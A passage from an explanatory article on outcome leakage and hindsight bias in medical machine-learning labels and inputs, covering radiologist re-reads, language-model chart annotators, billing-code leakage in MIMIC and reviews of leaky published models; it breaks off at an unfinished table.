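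These ratings are direct evidence about datasets of diagnostic errors or avoidable harm, where the label is a rating of the same kind. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* warns that reviewers who know the outcome will overestimate how probable the correct diagnosis looked at the time. The ratings are not diagnoses, though, and they don't show that a reviewer would mislabel sepsis.

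### Radiologists who re-read earlier scans

Some women develop breast cancer after a normal screening mammogram but before the next one is due. Screening programmes re-examine the earlier mammograms in these "interval cancer" cases to see whether anyone missed a sign. An AI developer might want to label the same mammograms as positive so that a model learns to find cancers sooner.

How radiologists do the second reading affects the result. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, a review, describes a pilot study in which radiologists classified some interval cancers as positive more often when they knew they were reviewing such cases than when they came across them unknowingly in routine work. In a small comparison of this kind, staff added the films of 21 interval cancers, under changed identifiers, to the daily work of three radiologists,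 whose readings classed 3 of the cancers as missed. The programme's normal review classed 6 as missed, a difference of only three cancers, even though its readers knew only that they were taking part in a special review, in which normal films far outnumbered the cancers.

The magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) study *The frequency of missed breast cancers in women* used a scale that helps to separate the two effects. Two radiologists who knew where the cancer had appeared reviewed the last negative scan. They scored the cancer as "invisible", as a "minimal sign" if something was there but would probably not have led to a recall, or as "visible" if the woman should have been recalled. This required them to judge both whether anything appeared at that spot and whether the first reader should have acted on it. Knowing the location helps with the first judgement, because they know where to look,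 but it could easily distort the second.

In a set of 172 breast cancers, 137 had subtle, nonspecific findings on an earlier mammogram at the site where the cancer later developed. Most of these findings looked normal or benign, and even reviewers who knew about the cancer accepted that some such findings don't warrant a recall. Labeling one of these earlier images "cancer" may be correct about the tissue, but if many healthy women have similar marks, a model trained on such labels could raise a large number of false alarms.

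### When later information makes a better label

Hindsight often helps with labeling. The surgeon who removed the appendicitis patient's appendix knew much more than her doctors had on Monday, so anyone labeling what was wrong with her that day should use the surgeon's finding. A model can legitimately be trained to predict that diagnosis from Monday's entries. But the label is a poor guide to what her doctors could have known on Monday. If Monday's entries contained no sign of appendicitis, neither a doctor nor a model should be penalized for missing it.

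Fischhoff also allowed in 1975 that an outcome can justify a change of view. Someone who has seen the Gurkhas win two of four similar wars, and then hears of another Gurkha victory, has good reason to raise their chances in the next one. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), he describes the bias as a failure to realise how much an event has changed one's view, which leaves open whether the change was justified. Learning and bias can also occur together. Groß and colleagues (2023) found that people who learned the true values of some objects misremembered their earlier estimates as closer to the truth, but also made better estimates for new objects. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* set out to replicate their work.

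Even justified learning can contaminate a label, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 patients have identical charts on Tuesday morning and 20 of them have sepsis. Five of those 20 later die, as do 4 of the other 80. A reviewer has the Tuesday chart and knows only whether the patient died:

- Of the 9 patients who died, 5 had sepsis, so the reviewer should raise the chance of sepsis from 20% to 56%.
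- Of the 91 who survived, 15 had sepsis, so the reviewer should lower it to 16%.

Both figures are correct, and this reviewer has no hindsight bias. But if the form allows only "yes" or "no", the reviewer will answer "yes" for everyone who died and "no" for everyone who survived. These labels are right for 81 of the 100 patients, one more than if the reviewer had answered "no" every time. They also match exactly who died, so a model trained on them would learn to predict death. Hiding the deaths from reviewers would solve this problem, but training them to resist hindsight bias would not.

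A positive result from Tuesday's blood culture is different because it is evidence of the infection itself, whether or not the patient survived. Dataset makers therefore have to decide which later facts reviewers may use, and allowing all or none of them will often be wrong. If a label is meant to describe what staff could have known on Tuesday, reviewers must not use even the culture result.

### Language models as chart annotators

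Researchers now also use large language models to label charts, which raises the same problem because a model given the whole chart is also given the outcome. Recent projects differ in how much of the record they give the model and in what they ask it to decide.

*Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) splits each hospital stay at a prediction time. The researchers generate questions from the notes before the split, such as whether a given event will happen before discharge. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, then answers them using only the notes after it. The model in training has to estimate

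P(event e occurs after t and before discharge | notes up to t),

where t is the time of the split. The time limit therefore applies to the model that predicts, while the annotator works entirely from later notes. That is appropriate for a label about a future event, and the annotator cannot reinterpret the early notes because it doesn't have them. It may still make mistakes. An event that nobody wrote down counts as not having happened, and a discharge summary also covers the days before the split, so the annotator has to work out the order of events. The method also doesn't suit a label for the patient's condition at t itself, such as whether she already had sepsis.

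*Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) includes a much narrower task, in which a language model is given one note and must determine whether it explicitly states that the patient has diabetes. The model is instructed to answer "false" if the note rules diabetes out or mentions it only in a relative. Later notes can't affect the label because the model sees only that one. Of these projects, this one comes closest to limiting the annotator to the record as it stood at a given time, but the task is to find a stated diagnosis, not to judge whether the patient had the disease.

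Other projects use documents that staff wrote with hindsight. *MIMIC-IV-Ext-22MCTS* (2025) uses a language model to extract events and their times from 267,284 discharge summaries, to build a dataset for predicting risk. Even if the model correctly dates a symptom to Monday, staff wrote the description of it at the end of the stay. *Leveraging LLMs for Predicting Unknown Diagnoses from Clinical Notes* (2025) tests whether models can infer diagnoses that are missing from the record, using 240 pairs of drugs and diagnoses from 20 MIMIC-IV notes. A vote among several model configurations was right 75% of the time, compared with 66% for the best single configuration. Using hindsight is reasonable here because these figures measure how well the models recover what the patient had, rather than what anyone knew on a particular day.

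Dividing a case into stages helps only partly. For *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), ten physicians marked "touchpoints" in published diagnostic cases, each covering the patient's evaluation or care at one time and place. The researchers used these annotations to develop a method for annotating all 7,102 cases with OpenAI's o3-mini. A researcher could use such marks to show a reader only the part of a case up to a chosen moment. But whoever writes up a case for publication usually knows the diagnosis before starting, and may choose details with it in mind.

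A language model is easier to test for this effect than a doctor, who cannot forget the outcome. A researcher can run the model on the chart as it stood on Tuesday morning, then give a fresh copy the complete chart and ask the same question about Tuesday. Any consistent difference between the two sets of labels comes from the later entries. If labels change from "no" to "yes" mainly for patients who died, even where no later test result supports the change, the model is probably using death as evidence of sepsis.

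## Experiments that add or remove the leaked information

The test suggested for language-model annotators, running them with and without the later entries, also works for prediction models. A researcher trains a model twice on the same patients and labels, once with the suspect information and once without. The difference in score shows how much of the model's accuracy depended on that information. The difference doesn't show whether the model should have had the information, which depends on when it became available and what the model is for.

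### Treatments among the inputs

The hypertension model that Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues criticised comes from *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2018). Ye's team had access to records covering almost 95% of Maine's population. They trained the model on the 2013 records of 823,627 people, of whom 92,512 were first diagnosed with hypertension in 2014. They tested it on the 2014 records of 680,810 people, predicting diagnoses in 2015. Its AUROC was 0.870, compared with 0.71 to 0.81 for earlier hypertension models.

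The critics found that five of the six inputs the model relied on most were lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide, enalapril, amlodipine and losartan, all common drugs for high blood pressure. Ye and colleagues had excluded people with a recorded diagnosis of hypertension, but not people who were already taking drugs for it. Someone who had been treated for years without a recorded diagnosis could therefore count as healthy in 2013 and as a new case in 2014, when a doctor entered the diagnosis. For such patients, the model would be identifying unrecorded diagnoses, which a doctor could also do by reading the list of prescriptions.

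The ranking alone doesn't show how many such patients there were. Doctors also prescribe several of these drugs for heart failure, and people with heart disease in the Maine data were more likely to receive a hypertension diagnosis the following year. The critics asked for a new AUROC, calculated after correcting for the leak. The journal invited the Maine study's corresponding author to reply but got no response.

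*Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* (2026) counts a man as having developed hypertension when a pharmacy first dispenses a blood-pressure drug to him, so the prescription is the label rather than an input. Its best model had an AUROC of 0.771. The study followed 13,519 men for ten years, a different cohort and follow-up period from Maine's, so the gap between its AUROC and Maine's 0.870 does not measure the effect of the leak.

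Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues measured a leak in another dataset. They trained a model to predict which COVID-19 patients would be admitted to intensive care, first with mechanical ventilation among the inputs and then without it. Ventilation usually starts only after a patient reaches intensive care. Removing this input cut the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.64 and the positive predictive value (precision) from 0.49 to 0.17.

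A drop of this size is not enough to show that an input is illegitimate. When Ye and colleagues tested the Maine model only on people aged 65 or over, its AUROC fell from 0.870 to 0.744, about as much as the COVID-19 model lost without ventilation. Much of that fall probably occurred because the model could no longer rely mainly on age to separate high-risk from low-risk people. Nearly 60% of the full test group were under 35, and few people that young are diagnosed with hypertension in a given year. Age is still a legitimate input because it is known at prediction time, while the timing of ventilation makes it a bad one. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues argue that no statistical method can identify leakage, so researchers have to work out how each input relates to the outcome over time.

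A small drop in AUROC after removing an input can also mislead, because other inputs may carry the same information. Suppose that in the earlier palliative-care example, every patient with the code also has an order for comfort medication, and nobody else does. Removing either the code or the order alone would leave the AUROC at about 0.80, and it would fall to 0.50 only if the researcher removed both. The Maine model had 169 inputs, 98 of them prescriptions, so even without the five drugs, it might still be possible to identify treated patients from the rest of their medication.

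### Entries from after the prediction time

Including everything that staff recorded after the outcome can make a model's scores almost perfect. Cifci, Öney and colleagues (2025) did this deliberately to check their model of six intensive-care outcomes in *Interpretable Adaptive Graph Fusion Network for Mortality and Complication Prediction in ICUs*. The AUROC rose above 0.98, compared with an average of 0.91 when they cut records off at the outcome. Even the 0.91 may be too high, because cutting off only the records of patients who had the outcome is a form of outcome-anchored sampling.

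In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) compared predictions of in-hospital death based on the first 48 hours of data with predictions based on the full record. A larger model read each patient's record as a sequence of events and turned it into a long row of numbers. Simple models then predicted death either from this row (the "dense" form) or from a version recoded into 3,072 features, of which only 16 are active at a time (the "sparse" form). The hope was that people could interpret the sparse form more easily. For comparison, a third simple model used the recorded events directly. The data came from MIMIC-IV and from eICU, a database of intensive-care stays at 208 US hospitals.

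| Dataset | Form of the inputs | AUROC, first 48 hours | AUROC, full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | Sparse | 0.871 | 0.998 |
| eICU | Dense | 0.880 | 0.967 |
| eICU | Events only | 0.827 | 0.855 |
| MIMIC-IV | Sparse | 0.836 | 0.997 |
| MIMIC-IV | Dense | 0.914 | 0.975 |
| MIMIC-IV | Events only | 0.864 | 0.945 |

The full records include comfort-care orders, the withdrawal of treatment and dying patients' laboratory results. Using them raises every score, but by different amounts. With full records, the sparse form scores best on both datasets. With records cut off at 48 hours, it scores worse than the dense form on both, and on MIMIC-IV it also scores worse than the plain events. The sparse form keeps only the strongest signals, presumably including comfort-care orders. A researcher who used full records to choose a method for MIMIC-IV would therefore have picked the one that does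 worst at 48 hours, even if they knew that all the scores were inflated.

Some of the increase may come from ordinary measurements, since a full record also contains more blood pressures and laboratory results. This comparison can't separate their effect from that of the entries that reveal the death, but neither the additional measurements nor those entries exist yet at 48 hours.

A single input can also leak the outcome. Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita built a model that used the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay to predict whether the patient would die later in hospital. When they audited it, they found that its inputs included the total length of the stay, which nobody knows until the stay ends. They describe the correction in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026). Without the length of stay, the AUROC fell from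 0.853 to 0.834 in one version of the model and from 0.840 to 0.820 in another. They also changed the scaling of some inputs in the same runs, so the leak's own effect may be larger or smaller than this drop of about 0.02.

The score gave no sign of this leak. Uddin and colleagues later improved how the model represents each measurement, for example by labeling which numbers are heart rates and which are oxygen levels. The improved model, without the leak, had an AUROC of 0.878 on held-out patients. The two figures come from different test sets, but they suggest that a leaky model can easily score lower than a clean one, so a moderate score is no evidence that a dataset is free of leaks.

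Removing a leak also doesn't show how the model would perform on live patients, because the new score still comes from finished records. Those records may contain vital signs that nurses had not yet filed at the 48-hour mark. Uddin and colleagues therefore call for a silent trial before anyone uses their model in a hospital.

### Records chosen by counting back from the outcome

To test for outcome-anchored sampling, researchers have to change which part of each record the model is given, rather than delete an input, because every input may be correct and properly dated. In *Temporal bias in case-control design*, Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021) did this for childbirth by comparing two common designs. A case-control study takes people who had an event (the cases) and people who did not (the controls), then looks back at what came before. A cohort study follows everyone forward from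 a date chosen without regard to the outcome.

From the 2015 claims of a large US health insurer, they took 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December and matched them by age and postcode with 30,000 women who did not give birth that year. The inputs were one month of diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions, plus age. In the case-control version, this was the month three months before the birth, or before a matched date for the controls. In the cohort version, it was January for everyone. The team then trained and tested models in three combinations:

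| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Case-control months | Case-control months | Highest |
| Case-control months | January | Lowest |
| January | January | In between |

Three months before giving birth, a woman is about six months pregnant, and her claims are likely to include antenatal visits and scans. A model trained on data from such months learns to recognise pregnancy. But a woman who will give birth in November has not yet conceived in January. Her claims show no sign of pregnancy, so the model predicts with high confidence that she won't give birth that year. Most of the collapse came from missed births of this kind. The training data for the January models included many such women, and those models' predictions for births in October to December were suitably uncertain.

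Part of the fall in AUROC occurs because January is a harder test. Suppose an ideal detector gives 1 to every woman who is pregnant and 0 to everyone else, and births are spread evenly over the eleven months. In the case-control test, every case is pregnant and no control is, so the AUROC is 1.0. In January, the detector misses roughly the women who will give birth in the last three months of the year, so it gives 1 to 8/11 of the cases, or 0.73, and to none of the controls. By the earlier formula for two-valued scores, the AUROC is (1 + 0.73 − 0) / 2, or 0.86.

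Training on the case-control data reduced performance further. The models trained on January data outperformed the case-control models on the same test, so the difference must come from the months used for training. This comparison is more useful to a developer because it distinguishes a badly trained model from a hard task.

Yuan and colleagues compared logistic regression, which gives each input a weight and adds them up, with a recurrent neural network, which reads events in order and can learn more complicated patterns. The network did better than logistic regression in the case-control test but worse in the January test when both had trained on case-control months. Presumably it had learned the signs of late pregnancy more thoroughly, and so was less accurate for women who did not have them yet. As with the sparse features on full records, the method that did better in the unrealistic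 test did worse in the realistic one.

The researchers chose childbirth because it is an extreme example. Pregnancy begins abruptly and changes a woman's medical records a great deal. A disease that develops over ten years might look much the same three months before diagnosis as it did a year before, in which case a case-control model would lose less performance. Inputs that never change, such as genes, don't cause this bias. Even the January test may overstate how well a model would perform in live use, because insurers often receive claims weeks after the visit.

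### Simulating measurements from before a heart attack

The same problem can affect a single risk factor. INTERHEART, a large international study, measured the blood protein lipoprotein(a) in patients who had just arrived at hospital with a heart attack and in people who had not had one. A later analysis of these data examined the protein as a possible predictor of heart attacks. But if a patient's level rises before the attack, a doctor who measures it years earlier will see a smaller difference between people who go on to have a heart attack and those who don't.

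Nobody had measured these patients' levels beforehand, so Yuan and colleagues simulated them. They drew 150,000 values from the published distributions for Chinese patients and controls. For each simulated patient, they:

- took the level at the time of the heart attack;
- chose a plausible earlier level from when the patient was healthy;
- drew a path from the earlier level to the later one;
- picked a random point on the path as the measurement a doctor might have made.

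They then recalculated how strongly the protein was associated with heart attacks. If the path is a straight line, a random point lies halfway along it on average, so the average difference between patients and controls should halve. One version of the simulation with straight paths gave 52% of the original association. Across all the gradual paths they tried, the figure ranged from 17% to 64%, depending on the shape of the path and how they chose the earlier level. It stayed close to 100% only if the level jumped at the beginning and remained high until the attack.

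These percentages depend on an assumed rise that nobody observed. Lipoprotein(a) levels are partly inherited, and if each person's level were constant, the bias would disappear. To check whether levels change, the team examined 28,313 tests from 7,128 Boston-area patients with repeat tests. The average result was 49.4 milligrams per decilitre, and a typical patient's results varied around their own average by about 12. Levels do change, but this variation is not evidence that they rise before a heart attack.

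The team also examined two conflicting studies of olive oil. A Spanish study had asked patients about their diet over the past year and found fewer heart attacks among those who consumed the most olive oil. An Italian study that asked about the past two years found no such effect. Yuan and colleagues imitated both designs with the diet records of nearly 100,000 American nurses, changing only how far back they looked. With one year of records, olive oil appeared to protect against heart attacks. With two years, only 41% of the simulated studies found a statistically significant effect. The choice of period could therefore by itself account for the conflicting results.

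### Predictions from clinicians' actions alone

Other experiments keep what clinicians did and leave out what they found. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021), which Yang and colleagues cite in their discussion of clinicians' judgement, studied 42.9 million stays at 973 US hospitals. The inputs were details known at admission, such as age, and the itemised charges for the first day of the stay. A charge shows that someone ordered a troponin test but not whether the troponin was high. One heart-attack patient's charges included two troponin tests, two blood cultures, a heart tracing, aspirin and a bed with a heart monitor. A doctor could guess from this list what the patient's doctors were worried about.

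The researchers compared their models with published ones that had used full records, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results:

| Outcome | AUROC, first-day charges | AUROC, published models with full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

For predicting death, the full-record model scores 0.45 above chance and the charges model 0.39 above, so the charges model achieves 87% of the full-record model's gain over chance. It achieves 89% of the gain for long stays and 78% for readmission. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with similar scores may be "looking over clinicians' shoulders", and that a model meant to guide individual decisions should first outperform the charges model.

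The two sets of models used different patients, so this was not a strict with-and-without experiment. The published models used 216,221 patients at two hospitals and had a full 24 hours of data. The charges models had data only up to midnight, which meant half an hour for a patient admitted at 11:30 p.m. The comparison therefore can't show how much the test results would have added for the same patients. Models that used only demographic and provider details achieved most of the published models' accuracy, so first-day orders did not account for all of the charges models' accuracy.

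A further test suggests that what an order reveals depends on the patient. The researchers trained one model on all admissions and another only on heart-attack patients, then tested both on heart-attack patients from 2018. The specialised model did better, despite training on far fewer examples. A troponin order may reveal a lot about a patient whose illness is unknown, but it reveals little when every patient has had a heart attack.

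A model that relies on orders can also mislead the doctor who placed them. Suppose a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and the result is normal. The doctor rules the condition out, but a model given only the order still predicts a high risk. If the doctor responds by ordering more tests, those orders might raise the predicted risk further.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, split each laboratory test into two parts and used each part to predict whether patients of two Boston hospitals would be alive three years later. The first part was the result, including whether the laboratory flagged it as too high or too low. The second was the timing of the order, which consisted of the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind. The data covered 669,452 patients and 272 kinds of test.

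For 174 kinds of test, the result, the timing or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the result did in 118 of these, or 68%. The white-cell count, which often rises during an infection, shows how this can happen:

| White-cell count | When staff did the test | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 a.m. | 85.4% |
| Too high | 4 p.m. | 91.4% |
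| Normal | Less than a day after the last one | 78.9% |
| Too high | At least a year after the last one | 95.3% |

Patients with a normal count at 4 a.m. did worse than patients with a high count at 4 p.m., because doctors see mostly sick patients in the middle of the night. Many of the early-morning tests were on inpatients, but this explained only part of the difference. A test order could itself also be a good sign. Patients who had a cholesterol or prostate cancer test were more likely to survive than others of the same age, sex and race, probably because doctors often order these tests at routine check-ups.

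Agniel and colleagues deliberately used very simple models, each with a single kind of test, so their findings don't show that timing would matter as much in a model with hundreds of inputs. Levels of some substances in the blood also vary naturally over the day, which could account for part of the effect. For most of the 210 kinds of test they analysed in pairs, timing and result together predicted survival better than either alone.

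The hour of a test is already known when a live model makes its prediction, so the model could use it, although like other traces of doctors' habits it may mislead at a hospital that works differently. A with-and-without experiment would show that a model depends on an input, whether that input is the hour of a test or a ventilator that the patient has not yet needed, but one can tell that the ventilator is a leak only by checking the dates.

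### Labels calculated from the inputs

In the autism datasets that *Label leakage unmasked* audits, the ten questionnaire answers that determine the label are also inputs, so the leak doesn't involve time. In the data on 1,054 toddlers, every child who scored more than 3 on the questionnaire has the label "autism traits" and no other child does. In the second dataset, which covers 6,075 older children and adults, everyone with the label scored at least 6, but so did 1,076 people without it, so the audit describes this rule as approximate.

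The audit combined the two datasets and trained the same kinds of model on three sets of inputs:

| Inputs | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Total score, ten answers and background details | 1.000 |
| Ten answers and background details | 0.946 |
| Background details only | 0.766 |

The background details were age, sex, jaundice at birth and family history of autism. Removing only the total score had little effect, because a model can approximate the total from the ten answers. The perfect AUROC in the first row also suggests that the rule for the older group is exact, since a model would be unlikely to classify everyone correctly if people with the same score had different labels. A cut-off of 7 instead of 6 might explain the 1,076 apparent exceptions.

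Even 0.766 overstates how well the background details predict autism. In the toddler data, 69% of records have a positive label, compared with about 30% in the other dataset. A model can therefore use age to infer which dataset a record came from, and so which label is more likely. According to the published counts, 728 of the 2,532 people with a positive label are toddlers (0.29), compared with 326 of the 4,597 with a negative label (0.07). A score that gives 1 to every toddler and 0 to everyone else would have an AUROC of (1 + 0.29 − 0.07) / 2, or 0.61, without using any other information. Removing the questionnaire thus exposed a second shortcut, which came from merging the datasets for the audit.

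Neural networks, though more powerful, scored slightly lower than the best conventional model on the background details, which suggests that those details contained little else that was predictive.

The label in these data is the result of a screening questionnaire, so removing inputs can't turn the data into a test of autism detection. A model given the questionnaire answers reproduces the scoring rule, and if the answers are removed, it predicts how the person probably answered. Testing whether a model can detect autism would require data on people whom clinicians had assessed independently of the questionnaire.

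## Reviews of published models that used information from after the outcome

An experiment on one model can show how much a leak raised its score, but not how many published models have leaks. To estimate that number, researchers check published papers for the information each model used. The most direct count, by Ramadan and colleagues, concerns ICD codes in MIMIC. They also tested how well these codes alone predict death.

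### Predicting death from billing codes alone

They used 422,534 MIMIC-IV admissions from 180,640 patients, and 8,417 of those admissions ended in death in hospital. The inputs were the final ICD codes for each stay, without vital signs, laboratory results or drugs. They divided the admissions by date, using 70% to train the models, 10% to adjust their settings and 20% for the final test. No patient in the training data could also appear in the test data.

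Using only billing codes, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.976, while random forest and XGBoost, two methods that combine many decision trees, had AUROCs of 0.971 and 0.973. The full-record model that Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues used for comparison scored 0.95. It used patients from other hospitals, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a list of billing codes would not normally be expected to do better than the whole record.

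These four codes had the highest odds ratios in the logistic regression model:

| Code | Odds ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Subdural bleed (around the brain) with deep coma | 390 | 29 to 5,284 |
| Cardiac arrest | 220 | 160 to 302 |
| Brain death | 113 | 13 to 948 |
| Palliative care | 98 | 83 to 116 |

An odds ratio is the factor by which a code multiplies the odds of death if the patient's other codes stay the same. If those other codes imply a 2% risk of death, adding the code for cardiac arrest raises the risk to about 82%, and adding the code for palliative care instead raises it to about 67%.

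The very wide intervals for coma and brain death suggest that few patients had those codes, so the codes probably contributed little to the AUROC. The two tree-based methods rank inputs by how much they help to separate patients overall, and both relied heavily on codes for end-of-life decisions. The random forest ranked palliative care first and do-not-resuscitate status second. XGBoost ranked do-not-resuscitate status first, acute respiratory failure second and palliative care fourth. The final codes don't distinguish patients who arrived at hospital with a do-not-resuscitate order from those who agreed to one when they were close to death.

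XGBoost also ranked superficial injury of the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye, 17th, although it is a surprising predictor of death. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that doctors who take the time to document a scratched eye probably have a fairly stable patient, so the code would predict survival. The ranking can't confirm this guess because it measures how much an input matters, not whether it raises or lowers the risk. The code could also be linked to a higher risk of death, since heavily sedated patients sometimes injure their corneas because their eyes don't close fully. Either way, the model would be using the code as a clue to how the stay went.

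Some of the strongly predictive codes may describe diagnoses made early in the stay. A ruptured abdominal aneurysm (odds ratio 31) or a bleed within the brain (26) is often the reason for the admission, and doctors may identify it within hours. The AUROC of 0.97 therefore reflects information from both the first day and the last. Ramadan and colleagues couldn't separate the two because MIMIC has no timestamps for its codes. Their result shows that the final codes contain most of the information needed to predict who died, but it doesn't show how well a model would do with only the diagnoses made by a given hour.

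### How many MIMIC studies use these codes

Ramadan and colleagues searched Google Scholar in November 2024 for machine-learning prediction models built on MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV. They sorted the results by citations per year, to avoid disadvantaging recent papers, and took the first 50 prediction studies for each version. Ninety-two of the 100 studies predicted something that happened during the same hospital stay, and 37 of those 92 (40.2%) used that stay's ICD codes as inputs, despite warnings against this in the documentation for both versions.

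The 37 studies include models for outcomes other than death, such as length of stay, delirium in intensive care, acute kidney injury, and low blood oxygen after staff remove a breathing tube. Finalised codes could reveal any of these outcomes. A long stay, for instance, gives complications more time to occur, so it tends to produce a longer list of codes.

This is a good estimate for a narrow group of papers. Ramadan and colleagues chose highly cited papers, which other researchers are most likely to copy, but less-cited papers may use the codes more or less often. Even a random sample of 92 papers would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

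The count also doesn't show how much the late codes improved any of the 37 models. A model that uses only a diabetes code might lose almost no accuracy if its developers took the diagnosis from an earlier stay instead, whereas a model that uses the code for cardiac arrest might lose a great deal. To measure the gain, someone would have to retrain each model without the late codes, as *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) did with survey data. Removing two inputs that normally follow a diagnosis lowered the AUROC of each of its ten models by about 0.05.

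The 40% figure may be too low for other reasons. Ramadan and colleagues counted codes only if a model used them as inputs, but some researchers also use final codes to choose their patients, such as everyone with a code for heart failure. A live system can't select patients this way on the first day of a stay. A study can also leave out the codes but leak other information, such as the total length of stay, which Uddin and colleagues found among their own model's inputs.

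Ramadan and colleagues suspect that the problem is at least as common in studies of private hospital data, though they acknowledge having no evidence for this and describe it as impossible to test. If researchers overlook MIMIC's explicit warning, they may make the same mistake more often with poorly documented data, especially when nobody outside the hospital can check their code.

There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Hospital researchers can ask the coders when they finalise codes, and may have access to a problem list with timestamps. Someone who downloads MIMIC has neither option, and may use the final codes because they are the only diagnoses in a convenient table. The 40.2% therefore can't be used as an estimate for hospital data in general, or even as a minimum.

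### Kidney disease models that repeat the diagnosis

Reviews of a single disease can examine the inputs more closely, because the reviewers know how doctors diagnose it. Chronic kidney disease, for example, is an abnormality of the kidneys' structure or function that lasts at least three months. Doctors usually look for it by measuring albumin, a protein, in the urine and creatinine in the blood, which they use to estimate how fast the kidneys filter. A model that receives these results can simply learn the doctors' cut-offs, much as the autism models could learn to add up the questionnaire answers.

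The researchers behind *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* searched one database, Scopus, for studies published between 2021 and August 2026. From 465 records they kept 169 studies, then checked whether each model's inputs came before its outcome:

| What the model did | Studies |
|---|---|
| Identified disease already present when the inputs were measured | 122 |
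| Predicted new kidney disease in people without it | 17 |
| Predicted how existing disease would progress | 24 |
| Combined current and future disease | 5 |
| Unclear | 1 |

Only 46 of the 169 studies (27%) clearly predicted a future outcome, although many of the others also used the word "prediction". The review describes many of the 122 as using laboratory values that help to define the disease, but it doesn't report how many. The closest figure it gives is the 123 studies it rated at high risk of bias for how they defined and measured the outcome. That figure includes studies whose only fault on this point may have been measuring inputs and outcome at about the same time, so it is not a count of models whose inputs revealed the outcome.

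The studies are also not all independent. Sixty of them used the same public dataset of 400 cases, and all 60 identified current disease. Several studies in the review reported accuracy close to 100% on data of this kind. If the inputs contain the diagnosis, each new study on the same 400 cases will find the same thing, and their agreement is not evidence that the models would work in a clinic.

*Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) scored studies by whether their inputs defined the disease or were close substitutes for the defining tests. Seven studies received the maximum score because they used both kinds of input. The review associates such inputs with unusually high accuracy, but accuracy alone is a poor way to detect them, because models trained without them in the review's own experiment were still right 92.5% to 97.5%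 of the time.

The same review found no temporal leakage in any study. It explains that most of the datasets were cross-sectional, so they describe each patient at a single point and don't record the order of events. Such data can't show whether a test came before or after the diagnosis, so the review's finding is not evidence that the inputs preceded the diagnosis.

### Catheter days that nobody could know in advance

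Sometimes an input's name is enough to show that it came too late. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* rated the inputs of 12 of 13 reports at high risk of bias, mainly because the models included information that staff could have only after the prediction time. The models were supposed to estimate a patient's risk of infection at about the time of admission or catheter insertion, yet seven of the final models used the total time the catheter stayed in.

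Catheter time had a large influence. In one study, the catheter stayed in for 21 days in patients who developed an infection and 7 days in those who did not. In another study's model, a long catheter time multiplied the odds of infection by 4.8, more than any other input.

The review treats such differences in catheter time as confirmation that the totals include days after the infection began, but the differences alone can't establish this. Each extra day with a catheter gives bacteria another chance to enter, so infected patients would tend to have longer catheter times even if staff removed every catheter as soon as an infection began. A model that runs every day could legitimately use the number of days so far. But these models make their predictions at insertion, when nobody knows how long the catheter will stay in, so the total is a leak whichever explanation is right.

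### Leakage counts across medicine

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) brings together 22 reviews that found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers in total. About 240 of these papers are from medicine or related fields such as genomics and nutrition research, based on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list that the two researchers keep.

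Very few of those 240 papers are known to have used information from after the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan put such inputs under "features that are not legitimate", a category that also includes other stand-ins for the answer. Among the medical papers behind the total of 294, they list only one with this fault, the hypertension model from Maine. Most of the others made mistakes in separating training data from test data. One review contributed 48 papers that had used the test data to choose their inputs, and another contributed 27 that had no separate test data.

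Illegitimate inputs may still be common. Reviewers can often find a mistake in splitting the data by reading the methods section, but to recognise an illegitimate input they need to know how the hospital produced each variable. Kapoor and Narayanan present their total as a lower bound, not a systematic sample. They also point out that most of the reviews looked only at the papers and not at the code, which may contain more errors.

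The total also depends on what the researchers include. In an earlier preprint of the same name (2022), Kapoor and Narayanan counted 329 papers from 20 reviews. They included all 62 papers from a review of radiology models, whereas the later list includes 16 of them, presumably because the other 46 had faults other than leakage.

By May 2024, the list had grown to 41 reviews and 648 papers. Two of the newer medical reviews mention illegitimate inputs, one covering 39 faulty radiology papers and the other 5 medical papers. But the list groups all of a review's faults together, so it doesn't show how many of these 44 papers used illegitimate inputs.

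### Papers that don't say when an input was available

Two other reviews directly assessed whether each model's inputs would be available when it was used. Both used PROBAST, a standard checklist for judging the risk of bias in prediction studies. In *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021) searched PubMed for machine-learning models from all medical specialties published in 2018 and 2019. They screened a random tenth of the 24,814 results, found 152 eligible studies, and assessed one newly developed model from each. In *Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning*, Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2022) reviewed 62 cancer papers from the first eight months of 2019, which coincidentally also contained 152 models.

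The table gives their answers to four of the checklist's questions. "Yes" includes "probably yes", and "no" includes "probably no".

| Question | All specialties: yes | No | Not reported | Cancer: yes | No | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
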